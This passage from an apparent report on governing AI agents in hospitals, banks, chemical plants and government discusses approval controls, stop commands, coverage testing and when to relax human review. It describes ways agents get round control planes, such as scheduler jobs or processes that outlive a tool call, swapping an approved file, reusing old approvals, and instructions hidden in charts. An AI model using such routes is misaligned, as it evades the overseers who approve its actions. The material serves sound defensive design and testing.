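Li and colleagues examined a case that shows the risk of a buyer relying on a supplier's tests. American hospitals widely adopted a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Independent researchers later found that it performed poorly and produced many false alerts. The model only made predictions, but an agent acting on them could have done more damage.

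Banks address this problem through an established practice called model risk management. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, and people who did not build a given model test it before the bank uses it. These testers need enough knowledge and standing to object. After deployment, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened and limits or withdraws the model if it gets worse.

Validators can check a credit-scoring model's predictions against which borrowers failed to repay. An agent is harder to validate because its behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and permissions. A language model that is harmless when it reads invoices may be dangerous when it can change a supplier's bank details. The inventory therefore has to list each agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions, and validators have to test the agent's actions as well as its predictions.

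They also have to decide which changes require a new test. Suppose a bank has five agents and updates each one every month, or 60 changes a year. If validating each change took five working days, the bank would need 300 working days a year, more than one full-time validator could provide. It could instead sort the changes as a hospital sorts actions. New wording in a customer message might need only a quick check, while a new payment tool would need full validation before anyone switched it on.

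The record should name the validator, the model's owner and the person who accepts the remaining risk, and identify the version they tested. If somebody adds a tool later, the control plane can compare the running version with the validated one and refuse payments when they differ. This check lets the software enforce the results of an annual review every day.

### Two people for one payment

Under separation of duties, a rule older than computers, the person who prepares a payment may not also approve it. Fraud then takes two people, and a second person can catch honest mistakes. A company could break this rule without noticing if it had one agent prepare payments and another approve them.

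Suppose a finance manager delegates both jobs. The payment system sees two agents with different credentials, but both act on the manager's authority, so the manager has in effect approved their own payment. The delegation chain makes this visible. Using the notation from earlier, the rule could be:

allow approval of payment *p* only if π₀(prepared *p*) ≠ π₀(approved *p*)

Here π₀ is the person at the start of each chain. The rule blocks the payment unless the two chains start with different people, however many agents come in between.

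Having a second agent, under a different manager, approve a payment doesn't guarantee two independent judgments. If both agents use the same model and read the same forged invoice, they may make the same mistake. The approving agent should get some of its facts from a source other than the invoice. For example, it could check the payment details against a supplier bank account that staff confirmed by telephone, instead of the one printed on the invoice. For large payments, a person should give the second approval.

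A related rule applies to a single agent that can both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier. Both tasks are ordinary, but together they let an attacker redirect money. The control plane could hold any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed within the past week, whichever agent changed them.

### A quarterly report that must stay inside

Tallam extends the idea of separation to information. In this example, an employee asks an agent to summarise a quarterly financial report and save the summary as a draft. The employee may read finance documents, write to a private folder and send material outside the company. The control plane deals with the request in stages:

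1. It checks the plan. The policy forbids reading finance documents and writing to an externally shared folder in the same session, but the draft folder is private, so the plan passes.
2. It limits the search to finance documents that the employee is allowed to read.
3. When the agent chooses the tool that opens the report, the control plane removes its permission to write outside the company for the rest of the session.
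4. It changes the request so that fields identifying individuals come back as stand-in codes.
5. It saves a checkpoint, lets the agent open the report and checks that the reply contains the codes.
6. It seals a record of the permissions, the changes and the rules behind them.

The third step can be written as:

Kₐ = Kᵤ \ {write-external}

Kᵤ contains the employee's permissions, Kₐ contains the agent's, and the backslash means "without". The employee keeps all their permissions, and the agent can still do its assigned task. Only the combination that could leak the report is removed.

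Tallam calls this separation of duty, but unlike the traditional kind, it involves no second person. It is closer to a rule that someone who has seen the accounts may not post letters that afternoon. The restriction ends with the session, so the saved summary would need a lasting label, like the one for psychiatric notes. The rule also doesn't stop the employee from emailing the summary personally, so the company has to guard against that by other means.

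The stand-in codes protect the people named in the report but not the profit figures. Even without names, a summary could be highly sensitive before the company publishes its results. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide what makes a financial document confidential, and a finance director is better placed to do this than a software engineer. The company's officers also keep the decision to publish.

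The example is a worked argument about a hypothetical employee and report. Separation of duties and independent validation are established practices, but applying them to agents raises new questions. A bank would have to test its answers on its own systems.

### A stop command in a chemical plant

In industry, an agent's mistake can move machinery or heat a tank. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant adjusts a reactor's cooling to save energy. The reactor is at 170 degrees and must not exceed 180. If a bad adjustment makes the temperature rise by 2 degrees a minute, the operators have five minutes before it reaches the limit.

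If an operator notices after three minutes, takes two more to find the cause and then restores the cooling, which needs another minute to have an effect, the reactor reaches 182 degrees. A human on the loop is too slow, even if the operator does everything right. If ordinary software restores the cooling at 176 degrees, it acts after three minutes and the temperature peaks at about 178.

Process plants already keep the control system separate from the emergency shutdown system. An agent should work within the control system and have no access to the shutdown system. A process engineer could also approve a range for the agent's adjustments, and anything outside that range would wait for the engineer's approval. Saving energy is rarely urgent, so waiting ten minutes before an adjustment does little harm, whereas taking ten minutes to catch a bad one afterwards may be far too long.

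The hospital's stop control would be dangerous at the plant. It refuses all further calls from an agent, and a drug order that never arrives does no immediate harm. But if the plant's agent has opened the valve that fills a tank but not the one that drains it, refusing its next call would leave the tank filling. The plant's stop command has to hand control to simpler software that brings the equipment to a safe state, and engineers have to define that state for every stage of the process. The same applies to a robot that is holding something heavy when somebody presses the stop button.

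Besides the agent's commands, the plant should record the reading of a separate sensor before the agent starts the next step, because a command to close a valve doesn't prove that the valve closed. It should also record who approved the permitted range and which version of the software was running. During maintenance, many plants let a technician put a personal padlock on a machine's power switch. No agent should be able to bypass that lock, and a physical lock can't be opened by software.

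### Classified and restricted information in government

Government work returns to the problem that Anderson studied in 1972, in which people with different security clearances share a computer. An agent makes it harder because it reads many documents and writes a new one. A cautious rule gives the new document the highest classification of anything that went into it:

label(output) = max(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ))

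If an agent drafts a briefing from 40 public documents and one secret document, the whole briefing becomes secret. Software can apply this rule without understanding the text. However, the rule also marks many documents as secret when they contain no secret information, and an official with the proper authority has to review them before anyone can release them.

Briefings that mix public and secret material can quickly use up reviewers' time, because each reviewer needs the right clearance. Suppose only two of an office's ten reviewers may read secret material, and each has three hours a day for reviews. If agents produce 60 mixed briefings a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the office needs ten hours of cleared reviewers' time but has only six. Running separate agents for public and secret material would help more than asking the two reviewers to work faster, since most briefings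 would then not involve secret documents.

The rule also fails when combining public facts reveals a secret. Fuel deliveries to three military bases might each be public, but a table of all three could reveal that an operation is about to begin. The rule labels the table public because every input is public. An official who knows about the operation would have to recognise the problem, and the people who write the rules can only try to anticipate which subjects to send to that official.

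The law also restricts the use of some information that is not secret. A tax office may hold a person's full income history, while an agent that handles housing benefit needs only confirmation of whether the income is below a limit. The tax system can answer "yes" or "no" without sharing the history. This protects the person better than sharing the full record and instructing the agent to ignore most of it.

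Official guidance on agents gives some help with benefits decisions. The report that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government would keep people in charge of high-impact and irreversible actions, and refusing someone housing benefit is at least high-impact. Singapore's framework would have software deny an action when no supervisor is available. In a benefits office, the effect of that default depends on the action. Denying an agent's proposal to stop a payment keeps the money coming, but denying a proposal to start one leaves the claimant without money. When an agent proposes to start a payment, the office therefore needs a deadline and another person to ask.

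A named official should make any decision to refuse or stop a benefit, and should give reasons that the claimant can challenge. The record has to contain the reasons the official adopted, the evidence and the rule. An agent's draft is not enough, because an appeal concerns the official's decision. SentinelAgent, the design for US federal agencies, requires each delegation chain to start with a human user. This identifies who began the work, but in a benefits case it matters more who made the final decision.

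The records may be as sensitive as the files they describe, so an investigator without the right clearance can't open them, and the agency can't copy them to an outside organisation. It could instead send out only a hash of each batch, with a random value added so that nobody can guess the contents. The agency would also need cleared investigators and an office responsible for reporting incidents, so that it doesn't go months without hearing about one, as happened in the Medicare portal case.

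### The same control in four places

The sectors can share the same basic components, but they should not copy one another's settings:

| | Healthcare | Finance | Industry | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff undo a mistake? | Often before the patient takes the drug, rarely after | Sometimes, if the bank acts before the money moves on | Software can restore a setting, but not an injured person or a spoiled batch | They can repay a benefit, but can't take back a disclosed secret |
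| Time to review | Seconds to days, depending on the patient | Usually minutes or hours before a payment leaves | Plenty before an adjustment, very little after | Often days for a benefit, none after a disclosure |
| Who answers? | A licensed clinician and the hospital | The approver, the model's owner and the firm | The responsible engineer and the operator of the plant | The official who decides and the agency |
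| Existing records | Patient charts, prescriptions and incident reports | Ledgers, bank statements and validation reports | Sensor histories and maintenance records | Case files, archives and logs of access to classified material |

Where the strongest control belongs depends on how easily an action can be reversed. A company can focus much of its effort on the hours between preparing a payment and sending it. An intelligence agency has no time to step in once an agent has sent a secret document to the wrong place, so it should focus on what the agent can read and where it can write. In the plant, the most important control is the one that acts automatically after a mistake, because the physical process continues while people decide what to do.

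The right default when no approver responds depends on how long the action can wait. A supplier can usually wait until tomorrow for its money, so the payment system can refuse the payment. The hospital can refuse a drug request by default only if the patient has enough of the drug left. A plant can't wait for an approval or refusal during an emergency, so its engineers must choose the safe response beforehand.

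A pharmacist who reviews orders and could lose their licence over one should be able to refuse it, open the underlying records and slow the queue without asking a manager. In a bank, the more common danger is that responsibility is spread across a committee, a validator and a model owner until nobody feels able to object. The bank's control plane should require one named person to accept each agent's remaining risk and give that person the power to switch the agent off.

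Existing audit practice determines how easily an organisation can find actions that bypassed the control plane. A company can compare its list of approved payments every morning with its bank statement, which its own agents cannot edit. A plant can make a similar check with independent sensors, and the hospital can use the pharmacy's list. Leaks of secret documents are harder for an agency to find, because they may leave no entry in anyone else's records. The agency could plant a few harmless false documents with distinctive details and watch for those details outside, but this would detect only some leaks, and only after they had happened.

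## Testing the system and deciding when to relax review

Few of the proposed designs have results from a working organisation, so a hospital that adopts one has to find out for itself whether it works. A high number of blocked actions proves little, because software that blocks every order also blocks every bad one. The hospital needs at least six measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | A test in the prescription service |
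|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions allowed | Harmful test actions that took effect ÷ all harmful test actions | Submit orders with doubled doses, discontinued drugs and reused approvals |
| Legitimate work blocked | Legitimate test actions refused ÷ all legitimate test actions | Replay past orders that pharmacists have confirmed were right |
| Actions checked | Actions with a control-plane decision ÷ all actions that took effect | Compare the control plane's log with the pharmacy's list |
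| Reviewer detection | Harmful requests that reviewers refused ÷ harmful requests they saw | Mix harmful requests with ordinary ones |
| Records reconstructed | Test orders whose full history an investigator recovers ÷ test orders examined | Give an investigator the records of 50 test orders and nothing else |
| Time to stop | Time from the decision to stop until the last action takes effect | Stop the order writer while its queue is full |

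The hospital should run the harmful tests on a copy of the service, connected to a dummy pharmacy, so that no patient can receive the wrong drug.

### Running the tests

Some faults appear only when the software runs. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) used 313 cases to test a layer that approves or refuses an agent's commands. The tests uncovered four defects that design reviews had missed. In one version, an agent could get a file approved and then swap it for another. A later version sometimes let an agent reuse an old approval. The hospital could test for the same defects by changing an approved order from 48 tablets to 480, or by submitting it twice.

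One run isn't enough to test a check that relies on a model. Jing told three language models to require approval before any dangerous operation, but they permitted 78 per cent of the dangerous operations. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49 to 71 per cent of the time, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

Successful routine work is also a weak test because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may have far too much access and never use it. The tests should include requests outside the agent's permissions, timeouts and several requests at once. Any permitted way of completing a task should count as a pass.

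The pharmacy's list can reveal only unchecked orders. To measure coverage more widely, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) uses records from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles nearly everything an agent's programs do. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something else, such as a network filter. Of the 15 paths it lists from an agent's decision to its effect, five bypass every type of control above the kernel. For example, an agent can leave a job with a scheduler or start a program that keeps running after the tool call ends. A control in the kernel can catch most of these, but it can't read the content of a request, so it couldn't distinguish a 10 mg order from a 100 mg one. The test workload used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the paper's predictions still rest on analysis rather than testing.

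A single coverage figure can hide the most important gap. If the control plane checks 5,988 of the day's 6,000 tool calls, its coverage is 99.8 per cent. But if the other 12 are all drug orders, 1 per cent of the day's orders went unchecked. The hospital should therefore report coverage for orders separately. Tallam uses "mediation coverage" differently, to mean the share of the seven mediation points at which software can intervene. A system that checks every tool call, but only at action commit, would score one in seven.

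Record-keeping should be tested under load, because Jing's log silently lost 9.7 per cent of records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31 per cent when eight did. If each order needs five records and each record independently has a 9.7 per cent chance of being lost, only about 60 per cent of orders will have a complete set. The prescription service makes one tool call every 4.8 seconds on average, so its agents would seldom write at the same time, but a backlog after an outage could make them do so more often.

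Tests of stopping should measure the time until the pharmacy accepts its last order, regardless of what the dashboard shows. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), an open specification for governing agents, calls for a kill switch that works in under a second. That is a good target for the switch, but not for the whole response. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes setting a separate time limit for each system, based on how quickly it could plausibly cause harm.

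### Safety and usefulness together

Jing's complete system cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent. It also refused six of the 54 legitimate tasks in the test, or 11.1 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 22 per cent. At 11.1 per cent, the prescription service would wrongly hold about 132 of its 1,188 harmless orders each day, and clearing them at three minutes each would take 6.6 of the pharmacists' 18 hours. A report that gave only the attack figures would omit these wrongful refusals and the work they create.

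It could also hide faults. One of Jing's four defects made the software stricter than intended, so it didn't show up in the overall results. A hospital that measured only harmful actions might mistake such a fault for an improvement.

Attack results should also separate exposure to an attack, prevention of the attack and preservation of the legitimate task, as *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) does. Suppose testers hide malicious instructions in 100 charts, the agents act on 40 of them and the control plane stops 36 of those. Only 4 per cent of the attacks succeed, but the agents ignored 60 without help from the control plane. The control plane stopped 90 per cent of the attacks that reached it, which better indicates how it would perform with a model that follows malicious instructions more often.

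Tallam argues that safety and usefulness mostly support each other, because a regulated company won't deploy an agent it can't control. Tallam therefore proposes measuring, among other things, the share of intended uses that an organisation can run on its real systems. This figure is useful, but a hospital could raise it simply by accepting more risk. Tallam has not yet measured it.

### What 51 out of 60 shows

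Suppose the hospital puts 60 harmful requests in front of its pharmacists in the test environment and they catch 51, or 85 per cent. Another 60 requests would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval estimates the range of true detection rates that fit the data:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p at 0.85, n at 60, and z at 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, the result is about 74 to 92 per cent. If software flags 90 per cent of the 12 harmful orders each day, as in the earlier example, the pharmacists would catch between 8.0 and 9.9 of the 12.

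This is good enough for planning staff time, and it shows that the pharmacists did much better on this test than people who click through requests. It doesn't show that they meet a minimum catch rate of 80 per cent, because the interval extends down to 74. If they kept catching 85 per cent, the hospital would need to test them on about 250 harmful requests to bring the lower end up to 80.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the test could mislead in other ways. Suppose 12 of the 60 requests involved an unread letter, and the pharmacists caught four of those and 47 of the other 48. They would still have caught 85 per cent overall, but missed two-thirds of the cases most like the methotrexate error. The average could also hide differences between pharmacists. If three pharmacists saw 20 requests each and caught 20, 18 and 13, the average would not show that one of them needs help or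 a lighter workload.

Harmful requests should also be as rare in the test as in the pharmacists' normal queue, where about one in 27 is harmful. At that rate, a test with 60 harmful requests would need 1,620 requests in total and 81 hours of review, which is all the available review time for four and a half days. The hospital could spread the test over several months. It should also count how many harmless requests the pharmacists refuse, since someone who refused everything would catch all 60 harmful ones.

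### Who has tested a control plane?

No independent evaluation of a control plane in live use appears to have been published. Toyoda and colleagues come closest, having tested other developers' products, including Microsoft's toolkit, but only in a laboratory.

Tallam tested the decision-making core in a reference implementation. Average decision times were about 5 to 15 microseconds in 20,000 runs on delegation chains of different lengths, with a 32-clause policy, and 99 per cent of decisions took less than 20 microseconds. Tallam's time budget for an agent's action starts at 100 milliseconds, thousands of times longer. The timings for individual chain lengths are less reliable, because a chain of one took 11.0 microseconds and a chain of four took 4.9, even though longer chains need more work.

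The implementation simulated the agents and the four enforcing planes, so its timings leave out enforcement, which is likely to take much longer. It also can't show how many attacks on live agents would succeed, how much legitimate work the agents would finish or how often they would interrupt people. Tallam suggests starting with AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security tests, and adding attacks specific to each sector.

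Other developers have tested their own designs on cases they wrote or generated. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) used 60,000 synthetic cases, which leaves little room for chance, but such cases can't reveal a kind of failure that their designers never imagined. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) reports that its controls reduced unsafe actions from 33 to 8 per cent, but it used only 12 test tasks, so the number fell from four to one.

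Syed and colleagues find that auditors also lack a rigorous, reproducible standard for assessing the trustworthiness of agents. They propose a six-phase lifecycle with a decision gate at each phase, but say that nobody has validated it in practice. A hospital can use it as a checklist, but passing every gate wouldn't prove that its service was safe.

### Four levels of autonomy

The Cloud Security Alliance's framework lets an agent earn autonomy in stages, which it names after jobs:

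| Level | What the agent may do | Some requirements for reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | – |
| Junior | Recommend actions, each of which a person must approve | Two weeks as an Intern |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | Four weeks as a Junior, more than 95% accuracy and a test by people who try to break in |
| Principal | Act alone within its domain and escalate unusual cases | Eight weeks as a Senior, more than 99% accuracy and tests that try to make the agent misbehave |

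An agent must pass five gates for each promotion: performance, security, business value, a record free of critical incidents, and approval from named people. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent.

The sequence is sensible, but the thresholds are too loose for prescriptions. An agent that was just over 95 per cent accurate could make almost 60 mistakes in 1,200 orders. The framework requires adversarial tests only for a Principal agent, although a Senior agent already acts without approval. A hospital should run these tests before it lets an agent place any order alone.

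Eight weeks without a critical incident is also weaker evidence than it sounds. An agent that seriously harmed one patient every six weeks on average would still have about a one in four chance of harming none in eight weeks. And staff might not yet have discovered an error made in the final week.

The framework also promotes an agent as a whole, although its reliability can vary between tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* keeps a separate record for each type of action. In the prescription service, a thousand correct renewals of blood-pressure tablets would then not count towards trusting the agent with methotrexate. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, also treats types of action differently. Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own workspace without asking, but a person must approve every computation they submit until there is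 evidence that they can do this reliably alone.

### Does repeated approval show that review is unnecessary?

In one passage, the framework's 95 per cent requirement refers to the share of recommendations that people accept, and in another it refers to accuracy. These measures can differ widely. In the framework's example of a healthcare IT team, people approved more than 95 per cent of the agent's recommendations unchanged, but the example includes no figure for how many were right.

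Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, software may be able to take over the decision. This would save time on work that really is routine. But people may also approve out of habit, as Salerno and colleagues warned, and a simple calculation shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose reviewers approve every harmless order, and compare a careful reviewer with one who catches 14 per cent of harmful orders, about the rate in Anthropic's coding experiment:

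| Share of orders that are harmful | Approval rate if the reviewer catches 85% | Approval rate if the reviewer catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.15% | 99.86% |
| 5% | 95.75% | 99.30% |

The worse agent gets a higher approval rate from the inattentive reviewer than the better agent gets from the careful one. A rule that automated any action with 99.2 per cent approval would let the worse agent act without review while still requiring review for the better one.

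The approval rate can also hide corrections. If a pharmacist changes the quantity on every order before approving it, the approval rate is 100 per cent, but an agent acting alone would get every quantity wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore measures approvals, unchanged approvals and correct outcomes separately. If reviewers make fewer changes but staff later reverse more actions, the reviewers have probably stopped checking the agent's work.

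The hospital can watch for this. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) tracks how long reviewers take, how often they refuse and whether they open the evidence. If approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence and nobody refuses anything for three months, it stops granting new autonomy automatically for that type of task. These signs can expose careless review, but they can't prove that reviewers are being careful, because someone can open a letter without reading it.

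### Evidence for relaxing review

Approvals become useful once a test has shown that the reviewers are paying attention. If R is the number of harmful orders they refuse and d is their detection rate, the number that the agent actually produced is roughly:

H = R ÷ d

Suppose pharmacists review 10,000 unchanged renewals of blood-pressure tablets and refuse four because they would have caused harm. If pharmacists detect 85 per cent of harmful renewals, the agent probably produced about five, or one in 2,000. But a count as small as four gives only a rough estimate, and the detection rate is uncertain too. At the pessimistic end of both ranges, the total would be about 14, or one in 700.

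The hospital can also have another pharmacist check a sample of orders without seeing the first decision. At 20 a day, this would cover 300 orders in 15 days. Even if all 300 were right, the error rate could still be as high as 1.3 per cent, the upper limit of the Wilson interval. To show that fewer than one order in 1,000 is harmful, the hospital would need about 3,840 orders without an error, which would take more than six months.

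This makes it hard to justify removing review from drugs such as methotrexate, where even one error in 1,000 may be too many. Routine blood-pressure renewals are a better place to start. The chief pharmacist could stop requiring approval for each one if:

1. The rule defines the group narrowly, for example as the same drug, form, dose and timing, with recent normal tests.
2. Both estimates of the error rate, including their upper limits, are below a maximum that the hospital set beforehand.
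3. The control plane checks every order in the group, and attacks on the test copy don't get through.
4. Investigators can reconstruct the test orders, and staff can stop the agent before the courier collects.
5. A named person approves the change and accepts the remaining risk.

The hospital should then keep checking a sample, because without any review it would no longer know the error rate. It should also base each decision to relax review on new orders. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) calculates how often people correct an agent over separate blocks of work, so that one good week doesn't count twice.

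### When to restore review

Evidence about a system can become outdated overnight. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) doesn't let expired or contradicted evidence support greater autonomy, and it treats results from a test environment as specific to that environment. For the prescription service, several changes should bring back approval for each affected order:

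| Change | Why the earlier results may no longer apply | What to test before relaxing review again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may make different mistakes on the same orders | Every saved test, with several runs of each |
| New tool | It may give the agent a route around the checks | Coverage, permissions and stopping |
| New data | A different chart layout may hide doses or letters | A fresh sample of orders, checked against the charts |
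| New partner agent | It may interpret a request differently or pass on malicious instructions | The whole workflow, including handoffs |

A serious error or a sudden rise in cancelled orders should have the same effect. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, automatically demotes an agent when its results in repeated tests or live use get worse, for example after a model upgrade. For drug orders, it is safer to restore review as soon as the model changes, because the saved tests cover only the mistakes somebody thought to include.

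If the supplier changed the model every month and each change required 15 days of full review, the hospital would spend 180 days a year on full review. It could reduce this to 60 days by accepting new versions only four times a year, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

Restoring review should be easier than relaxing it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI, lets any member reduce an agent's autonomy without formal approval, and requires the team to reduce it when there are too few people to check the work. In the hospital, reducing autonomy would send more orders to pharmacists who were already short of time, so the coordinator would also have to start fewer renewals.
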